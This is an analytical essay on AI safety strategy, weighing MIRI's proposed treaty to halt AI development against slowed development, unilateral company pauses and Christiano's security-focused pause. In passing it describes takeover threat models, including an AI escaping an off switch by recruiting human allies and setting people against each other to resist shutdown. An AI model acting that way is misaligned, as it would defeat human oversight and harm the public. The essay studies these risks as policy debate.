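Users can still trick frontier models into doing things the developers tried to prevent, so Scher and colleagues also doubt that developers will manage the much harder job of aligning a superintelligence. A critic can make the same argument about governments. It should be easier for the United States to keep its own companies' chips out of China than to police the whole world, yet smugglers have probably taken at least 100,000 H100s there.

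Scher and colleagues reply to ten objections in the body of their paper, but not to this one. MIRI could use Grace's answer that officials don't have to understand a technology to obstruct it. Ill-informed regulations slow things down every day, usually by accident, because there are many more ways for a project to go wrong than to go right. An inspector can mistakenly refuse a harmless training run without doing much damage, but everyone may die if an engineer mistakenly approves a superintelligence.

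The people enforcing a halt would also have different motives. A company can release its product sooner by skipping a safety test, but an American inspector in a Chinese data centre would have strong reason to search carefully. The comparison with smuggling is a little unfair, because China's government has little reason to help enforce American export controls and would have much more reason to enforce a treaty it had signed out of fear.

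This works well for counting chips and closing large data centres, where crude enforcement is good enough. It works less well for the ban on research, because officials would have to decide which new methods bring superintelligence closer while still allowing research on medicine and self-driving cars.

It doesn't work at all for ending the halt. When a group of researchers announces that they have solved alignment, somebody has to judge whether they are right, and MIRI thinks a crash programme would fail at this step. A halt would leave time to train better judges, and MIRI hopes that officials could at least recognise successful human enhancement. But if careless officials would approve a plausible wrong answer during a race, MIRI needs to explain why their successors would reject one after twenty years of pressure to end the halt.

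### Slow development instead of a halt

Governments with enough political will to halt AI development could instead use it to develop AI slowly under supervision. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described this option in an October 2025 post on "Plans A, B, C, and D", which matches each plan to a different amount of political will. Plan A, which assumes a great deal of it, is to slow development through an international agreement and spend the extra time on safety.

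The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a detailed version in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal, share their safety research and reach superintelligence in 2040, about ten years later than the group expects without a deal. Change would still feel fast, since only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s, as Rodriguez and Cox note in their introduction to an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

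The group calls a complete shutdown "Plan S". It is sympathetic to the idea but thinks governments would be hard to win over and the agreement would be unstable.

Plan A and MIRI's proposal need much the same enforcement. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the United States and China don't trust each other, so the deal has to be worth signing even for a government that expects the other to cheat. Under Plan A, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and make sure both knew where all existing ones were. Once governments had this much control over each other's chips, a complete stop would take only a few more steps, so it isn't obvious that Plan A needs much less political will.

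One argument for continuing slowly is that a halt may not last. Stronger models would give safety researchers better systems to study and better assistants, so if the agreement is going to collapse after ten years, people might as well spend those years doing that research. People may also be more willing to support the agreement if they keep benefiting from AI.

Soares has answered this directly. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes him calling Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has ever seen, though he doubts it would work. He expects people and AIs working on alignment together to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to accept this and stop. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence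 that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown, which he says "has a shot".

Scher and colleagues share Bensinger's doubt that an AI could be both safe enough and capable enough to do the alignment research. They concede that the approach might work if companies had a plan for it and were much more cautious than the field is today, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. Officials overseeing a supervised project would also have to judge repeatedly whether one more step was safe, whereas under a halt they would enforce a fixed limit. That is a good reason to prefer a halt if officials are careless.

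Soares's answer is less convincing where it depends on how people respond to warnings. He expects them to ignore a warning during supervised development, but a halt requires them to heed one. He could reply that both outcomes are uncertain, and he does say that a successful switch would take unusual competence and luck. But any comparison has to assume the same governments in both cases. Governments frightened enough to sign MIRI's treaty would also be more likely than today's to stop a supervised project that was going badly.

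The remaining disagreement is technical and concerns how much researchers could achieve in a decade of cautious progress. In the earlier invented example, a signed halt has a 50% chance of holding and a 60% chance of ending safely if it holds, which gives it a 30% chance of succeeding. If a shorter agreement on slow development had a 70% chance of holding, researchers working under it would need about a 43% chance of success to match that. Greenblatt's supporters could reasonably expect them to have it. MIRI's leaders expect less, for the same reasons they are pessimistic about alignment in general, so they can prefer a halt without applying a double standard.

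Slow development has its own problem, which Forethought calls "dry tinder". Chips would keep piling up during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power. The AI Futures Project proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's chips if the deal breaks down. Forethought doubts that this would deter the United States, which is ahead and could copy its models and methods elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres. MIRI's draft would reduce the problem by letting governments cap chip production. But a halt has to keep its political support for as long as a slowdown does, and probably longer.

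Greenblatt also thinks Plan A would be fairly useful even if governments carried it out only partly or badly. MIRI's plan may be less useful in that case, because even one large country that kept going could undo it. However, Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, and those early steps would be useful under either plan.

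### The treaty under MIRI's own scrutiny

MIRI judges alignment proposals by the worst case. It asks whether a method would work the first time it mattered, against an AI smarter than its designers that was looking for a way around it.

A critic could ask the same of the treaty. It would fail if a government hid 10,000 smuggled chips, vetoed inspections of its own sites, picked loyal researchers, had them use permitted AI models to find better training methods, and finished before anyone was certain enough to risk a war. It would also fail if somebody had an idea so good that four desktop computers were enough to build an unprecedentedly powerful AI, which Bourgon told Clearer Thinking might happen one day.

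MIRI does not claim that the treaty would survive such a test. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger from secret state projects and from countries that refuse to join. They are "optimistic" that strong verification and political will would be enough to stop rogue states, but say they may not have found the best balance between effectiveness and political viability. MIRI would be unlikely to accept an alignment proposal described this way. Bourgon also thinks a halt could work without catching everybody. He would stop the large training runs and rely on a growing taboo for much of the rest.

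*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* offers a different defence. It reports that of the four strategies Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared, the off switch and halt depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. But having few conditions doesn't help if one of them is very unlikely. A plan that needs one thing with a 3% chance of happening is less likely to work than a plan that needs three independent things with a 50% chance each, which works about 12% of the time.

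There are better reasons for judging a treaty less harshly. People should assume the worst when something smarter than they are is searching for their mistakes. At least until they had strong AI to help them, those cheating on a treaty would be humans with limited money who would rather not die. Grace thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat every force as unlimited, so a regulation that misses one dangerous project looks worthless to them. In practice, a rule that stops most projects can delay dangerous AI by years.

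Failure also has different consequences. A secret project that evades the inspectors would probably have existed without the treaty, alongside many legal ones, so a failed treaty leaves the world mostly in the race it was already in. If an alignment method fails after convincing people that it's safe to build a superintelligence, they build one when they might otherwise have waited, and it kills them.

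But MIRI doesn't expect companies to wait unless governments make them. If a company is going to build a superintelligence anyway, using an unreliable alignment method doesn't rule out a safer alternative, so the method only has to improve the odds. Like a treaty that fails half the time, an alignment method that fails nine times in ten may be well worth having, as long as nobody builds a superintelligence because of it. MIRI could reply that such methods do encourage people to build, by making the risk look manageable. That would be a reason to be careful about promoting them, but it has nothing to do with how they perform in the worst case, and Scher and colleagues don't make the argument in the body of their paper.

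The charge of a double standard is strongest here. MIRI can reasonably recommend an imperfect treaty because it would improve the odds, but then it can't dismiss an imperfect alignment method just because a sufficiently clever AI would defeat it. It has to compare how much each would help, and it might still conclude that the treaty would help more.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, agrees that any treaty would be vulnerable to cheating, because a country that secretly built a superintelligence with roughly human values would gain so much. He wants governments and companies to declare publicly that a future superintelligence should deny cheats their gains or punish them. A cheat whose AI respected that declaration would gain nothing, and one whose AI ignored it would have built something nobody could trust. This might deter some people,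 but not a government that was sure it could train an AI to obey its orders and ignore everyone else's declarations. Manheim expects the declarations to have only a marginal effect.

### The opposite double standard

Before critics accused MIRI of being too hopeful about politics, Grace accused people worried about AI of not being hopeful enough. She imagined a conversation in which they propose to build a perfectly good godlike AI, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they answer that coordinating so many people would be delusional. In her view, they met enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated political obstacles as reasons not to try, and Yudkowsky would have given up in 2005 if he had thought about alignment that way. *Our current big stupid*, a 2024 LessWrong note, makes the charge more rudely. It says that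 from 2013 to 2023 the answer to "How do we stop people from building dangerous AIs?" was "research how to build AIs", while asking governments to ban them seemed gauche. It adds that the same people are still unprepared for a moment when 40% of the public realises that AI could take over. The charge fits MIRI's leaders before 2023, who pursued alignment against very long odds but thought a worldwide halt barely worth discussing. It now fits anyone who funds alignment research despite its small chance of success but rejects a treaty only because its chance is small too.

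## Revised judgement or last resort

MIRI's leaders gave up on one long shot, alignment research, between 2020 and 2022, and took up another, treaty advocacy, in 2023. They may have learned something that made treaty advocacy look better. They may have known it was a poor plan and chosen it because everything else was worse. Or they may have talked themselves into it because it was the only plan left.

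Suppose a storm is heading for an island, and a woman can leave by ferry or in a neighbour's small plane. She gives the ferry a 30% chance of getting through and the plane 5%. Then the ferry sinks in the harbour. If she learns that the pilot has already flown through two similar storms, and raises her estimate for the plane to 15%, she has changed her mind on evidence. If she learns nothing new and takes the plane anyway, still giving it 5%, she is choosing the best of several poor options, which is also rational. But if she decides that the plane has a 30% chance because it is now the only way off the island, she has made a mistake, since the loss of the ferry doesn't make the plane any more likely to get through.

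She boards the plane in all three cases, so the mistake doesn't matter until somebody offers her a place in a storm cellar that gives her a 10% chance of survival. She accepts if she still thinks the plane gives her a 5% chance, but if she has talked herself into believing it's 30%, she turns the offer down and halves her chance of survival.

Calling the treaty a last resort therefore doesn't show that MIRI has reasoned badly. Bourgon more or less called it one when he wrote that every other plan seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI would be making the third mistake only if it had raised its estimate of the treaty's chances because alignment had failed.

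Bad news about alignment can make a treaty more likely, since governments have more reason to stop a technology that nobody can make safe. But this works only if governments hear the news and believe it, and MIRI's leaders lost hope in alignment years before most politicians had heard of the problem.

### What the record shows

The three explanations predict different things about what MIRI said and when.

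| What to check | Changed its mind on evidence | Chose the best of poor options | Inflated the last option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions for changing course | Stated beforehand | Not needed | Missing, or supplied afterwards |
| New evidence | About governments | About any of the options | Only about alignment |
| When hope in a treaty rose | When governments or voters showed interest | Hardly at all | When alignment failed |
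| Published odds | Whatever the evidence supports | Low | High, or no longer mentioned |
| Dissent | In the open | In the open | Hidden |
| What would end the campaign | Bad news about governments | A better option | Nothing |

MIRI did not say before 2023 what would persuade it to campaign for a treaty. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it was "searching for plans that we believe may yet have a shot at working", as MIRI later quoted him, but he didn't say how it would recognise one. By 2022 Yudkowsky had explained what an adequate agreement would have to achieve, and he did not lower that standard when he began to ask for one. He had not said, however, how willing governments would have to look before MIRI worked for an agreement. Few organisations write down such conditions, so the omission counts only a little against MIRI.

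Some of the evidence from 2023 did concern governments. The reception of Yudkowsky's TIME article and the interest of senators suggested that people with power could be persuaded, although none of them had offered to sign anything. This evidence should raise a low estimate slightly. For example, if MIRI had given an agreement a 1% chance, and thought such a friendly response was three times as likely if governments could be persuaded as if they could not, it should have raised its estimate to just under 3%. Bourgon's "a little less bleak" is about right for a change of that size.

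The timing is better evidence. MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in alignment by April 2022. If they had been overrating treaties because no other option was left, their opinion of treaties should have improved around then. But in October 2022 Soares was still arguing that even a frightening AI accident would change little. The leaders became more hopeful about treaties only after the public reacted to their warnings in early 2023. Bourgon also reported the two changes separately in the strategy update.

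Nobody outside MIRI can see what its leaders privately believed, and one change remains unexplained. By January 2024 MIRI was counting on groundwork that would become useful after an AI disaster, which is hard to reconcile with what Soares had written about warning shots. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, complains that some people in the field changed their minds about pausing AI without publicly admitting their earlier mistakes, and thinks this makes others likely to repeat them. MIRI was more open about alignment, admitting that its main research push had failed and that it used to have much more hope in a technical solution. But it did not discuss Soares's argument in the update.

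MIRI also published low odds and Lisa Thiergart's dissent in 2024, but it has been less forthcoming about the odds since. The wording becomes more confident even within *The Problem*, which says in its introduction that certain policy steps "might be able to avert catastrophe", but in its list of key points that catastrophe "can be averted".

A commenter under the 2024 update suggested another explanation, that MIRI tends to be overconfident in whatever it currently believes. In 2011 the commenter had argued with MIRI because it seemed too sure that it could quickly build and align an advanced AI, and now it seemed too sure that alignment was out of reach. The commenter put the chance of doom from an alignment failure at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeded at about the same, and considered this more than enough to justify a pause. If the commenter is right, MIRI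 underestimated alignment's chances rather than inflating the treaty's to comfort itself, and that would make the treaty look like the best option when it might not be.

Another commenter worried that if alignment research seemed to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Someone replied, and a MIRI employee agreed, that MIRI should say what it believes anyway, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if it turned out to be wrong about alignment.

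### What would make MIRI give up the treaty

Good news about alignment would probably shift the priority away from a treaty. The same employee wrote that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world, which is the old idea of a pivotal act. In that case, the employee would not have wanted to make the act less likely to succeed just to improve the odds that the United States and the European Union would agree to monitor large computing clusters.

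MIRI has been less clear about what political developments would change its mind. After OpenAI published its plan for alignment research, Yudkowsky and Soares challenged Anthropic and DeepMind, in a post written up by Rob Bensinger, to produce plans too, possibly with branches for crucial uncertainties. MIRI's own plan has a branch for governments that won't agree to a halt yet, which is to build an off switch, but that also needs willing governments. MIRI doesn't explain in its main statements what it would do if Washington and Beijing refused both the halt and the off switch for another five years.

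The AI Futures Project has published a plan with such a branch. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international deal, either MIRI's halt or the slower development that the group calls Plan A. "If, and only if," the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, the United States should resume, as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland at least specifies what would end the pause, though officials could argue for years about whether the talks had failed.

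MIRI could answer that no fallback is worth planning for, because racing slowly to superintelligence would still kill everyone. If it believes that, it can consistently pursue a treaty with a 1% chance of success as long as that chance remains. MIRI has also abandoned a failing strategy before. It began a research push in 2017, and about four years later Soares said the push had largely failed. Bourgon wrote that MIRI should "just ditch" any old belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong.

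The treaty campaign has now lasted almost as long. It will be harder to judge, because researchers can see that a method doesn't work, whereas campaigners can treat every disappointing year as preparation for the next crisis. A few public milestones would help. For instance, MIRI could say it would reconsider if neither government had registered its large chip clusters by the end of 2028.

### Believing a plan because one needs it

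Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post contains a rule for this situation. An imagined reader proposes to act as if a clever but almost certainly doomed scheme will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't. Yudkowsky rejects this, arguing that people who assume something unlikely because they need it to be true have stopped planning for the real world and tend to do it again. He does not object to working on a long shot while knowing that it is one.

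MIRI repeated the rule in the 2024 update, where it warned against "piling on optimistic assumptions" and thinking as if the world were more hopeful than it is. MIRI follows the rule in that update, since it admits how unlikely a treaty is.

The rule is a bigger problem for MIRI's plan to end the halt. Bourgon hopes for an agreement that lasts ten or twenty years, and Soares and Yudkowsky want enhanced people to solve alignment in that time. Commenters under the update disagreed about whether enhancement could come so soon. One thought that selecting embryos would take decades or generations, and saw no way to make gene editing or uploading work within the next few decades. Another answered that geneticists already know enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though the gain in adults would probably be much smaller. A third objected that uploads would be controlled by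 whoever owned the server they ran on.

Several people asked why MIRI didn't fund enhancement. One was told that MIRI would probably do better to encourage others than to switch to such work. That may be a sensible division of labour for a small institute. But if MIRI expects enhancement to arrive in time mainly because the plan fails without it, it is doing what Yudkowsky told his imagined reader not to do. To avoid that, it would need to estimate how long enhancement will take without relying on how long the halt is likely to last.

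Hope can sometimes help bring about the thing hoped for. A government that will stop only if it expects its rival to stop is less likely to sign a treaty if everyone says treaties are impossible. Campaigners therefore have a reason to talk about success that doesn't apply to alignment researchers, because optimism doesn't make a superintelligence safer. This reason justifies Bourgon in telling the public that an agreement is possible, but it would justify a higher private forecast only to the extent that such talk changes what governments expect of one another.

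### What a campaign has to say

A charity can expect to raise less money if it tells donors that it will very probably fail or that the danger is small. The most useful fundraising message is that disaster is nearly certain without action but that action can still prevent it. MIRI's public message is very close to this. It may still be true, but readers can infer little from it about what MIRI's leaders privately expect, because the leaders would have had reason to say much the same thing whether they gave a treaty a 2% or a 20% chance.

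The odds are even harder to mention in advertising. In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign with the agency Don't Panic, planning to show a video in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York. The LessWrong user rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, quotes Bourgon's explanation that the public never agreed to the risks of superintelligence, and that the campaign lets people see what they are being signed up for "and say no". The video doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten anyone, so rcc doubted that it would persuade people new to the subject. Another user thought it was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies. A cinema advertisement would not normally include a forecast, so people who know MIRI only from such advertisements will not learn that it thinks the campaign will probably fail.

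Statements deserve more weight when they hurt the people who make them, and MIRI's statements about alignment did hurt MIRI. One commenter wrote that by "giving up" MIRI had severely demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Someone replied in MIRI's defence that people should do what they think works, not what they think won't work but might trick others into trying. An institute that cared mainly about attracting money and recruits would hardly have announced that its central research had failed, or told its supporters that the new plan was also very unlikely to work.

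The companies that MIRI criticises have far more money at stake. Lifland quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a condition for changing course, and MIRI has given none for the treaty. But Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met, and it would lose most of its business if it stopped.

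### The argument over "Against SURA"

Some people who share much of MIRI's fear and also want a worldwide pause have chosen a different fallback. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a post called "Against SURA". Alexander used SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that AI companies worried about alignment must stop even if their rivals don't, that worried employees must quit, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others carry on.

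MIRI wants governments to stop together, so its position is slightly different from this. But the argument matters for MIRI because it concerns what people should do while no treaty exists.

Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Until one of these can be arranged, he wants those companies to stay in the race. He uses the name Plan C for every course other than a global pause, so it includes the companies' own pause. (His "Plan A" covers every plan for a global pause, including MIRI's, so it is broader than the AI Futures Project's plan of the same name.) Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes how Plan C would work:

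1. The safety-minded companies race, and widen their lead over the others as far as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi and quoted Soares's reaction to Plan A, explains the reasoning behind this in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so Plan C works in a large share of the worlds where people survive. Many things that make a pause more likely also make Plan C less likely to work. For example, if every worried researcher left the leading companies, the people who remained would care less about safety.

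The formula for the chance of survival explains how Alexander and MIRI can disagree without either being irrational. In the earlier example, alignment without a halt had a 2% chance. Suppose a wave of resignations raises the chance of a treaty by one percentage point but makes alignment less likely. The resignations help overall if they remove less than about 15% of that 2% chance. Someone who gives alignment without a halt a 20% chance has ten times as much to lose and gains less from a treaty, so the resignations do harm if they remove more than about 1% of that 20% chance. People can therefore agree that a treaty would be best and that it is unlikely, and still give the same employee opposite advice.

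Mowshowitz thinks the need for a fallback is Alexander's best point. He isn't convinced that alignment under Plan C is hopeless, though he respects people who think it is. But he denies that raising the alarm usually harms Plan C. He argues that many actions help both plans, and that quitting a leading laboratory and explaining why is obviously one of them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic two months earlier is a good example, since the heads of three AI companies called for a slowdown afterwards. Mowshowitz also thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone.

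Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He compares it with the plan of an American entrepreneur who openly wants the United States to dominate AI. Alexander's version has a much kinder tone, but in both plans the good side builds a dangerous technology quickly so that the bad side doesn't get there first. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that thinks it is the responsible one speeds up, they all speed up. He says he has only medium confidence in any of this.

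Alexander replied that he had never told anyone to surrender after failing to strike a bargain. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, prefers an analogy in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second militia is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest its members too.

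Alexander imagines people who are too weak to stop the other side, whereas Pace imagines a government that can stop both. The conclusion depends mostly on which comparison is used. A government that can halt every company should follow Pace, and MIRI is trying to persuade governments of this kind. An engineer at Anthropic has no such power and can't work out from MIRI's case for a treaty whether to stay or leave.

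In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a safety researcher who has worked at several AI laboratories, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a pause. Irving proposes that one leading company stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products. If no other company follows, it resumes the research. The company can choose its own definition of a pause, which is much easier than agreeing on one with its rivals. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, as Alexander might expect, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing, and companies rarely do that.

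Irving doesn't share MIRI's pessimism. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records an August 2026 debate in which Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". When asked to show with his hand how much he disagreed, Irving held it high. He nevertheless became one of the best-known defenders of a pause. Alexander, who is more afraid of racing than most people, had argued against that pause.

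### Christiano's narrower pause

Paul Christiano has more inside knowledge than most critics of the AI companies. He led alignment research at OpenAI, heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reported from Toronto in November 2026 that Christiano opened a lecture series by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano described the risk as "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would sharply slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

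He gave shorter-term figures to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in the same period at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. He also thought that no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another, but Bensinger expects them to fail.

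Christiano's recommendation was much more limited than MIRI's. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect their models and methods from theft. Otherwise, if they later wanted to slow down for safety, a rival could steal their work and race ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work.

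Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board, and he admitted that few people share his view. But this pause has a clear end point and needs far fewer parties to agree than a treaty does. He thought it reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed. Although it would not solve alignment, it would keep open the option of slowing down later, much as MIRI's off switch would, and it could begin before any government acted.

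He also gave a reason not to rely on an off switch for too long. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that if a government tried to shut down a powerful AI, it could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. An ordinary person would not know whether the real problem was the AI, the companies or a government abusing its power. A switch that works on today's systems may therefore fail against later ones, even if the hardware still works.

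### What the different choices show

People who are very worried about superintelligence have variously come to support a treaty campaign, an American pause followed by negotiations, a race led by the safest companies, and a halt to algorithm research at a few laboratories. The case for a treaty therefore depends on pessimism about alignment and also on how likely governments are to agree, whether a halt would end better than a race, and whether campaigning damages the alternatives. A person who thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be much worse than an American one will also judge the risk of a failed treaty differently from someone who doesn't.

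Wanting a pause doesn't require pessimism about alignment either. Dai thinks that without a pause of several decades, other problems may go unsolved, such as understanding consciousness well enough to know whether AI systems suffer, or working out how to stop a few people from using AI to take power permanently. These would be reasons to wait even if somebody solved alignment tomorrow. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping AI too much would do very little harm compared with stopping it too little, and that a society that stopped would be unlikely to forget about such a useful technology forever.

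However, most of the people who chose differently from MIRI are less pessimistic than it is. Christiano sees an even chance that there will be no takeover in the next three years, while MIRI's research leadership gives humanity less than a 10% chance without aggressive government action. If Christiano came to share that estimate, he might well want a much wider halt. Alexander's fallback would also be much less appealing at MIRI's odds, because it preserves a chance that MIRI thinks barely exists. They therefore disagree partly about alignment itself, and only partly about what to do when alignment looks hopeless.

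Thiergart's dissent is a better test because she worked at MIRI and shared its alarm. She and Bourgon could agree on how dangerous superintelligence was and still disagree about which audience would listen.
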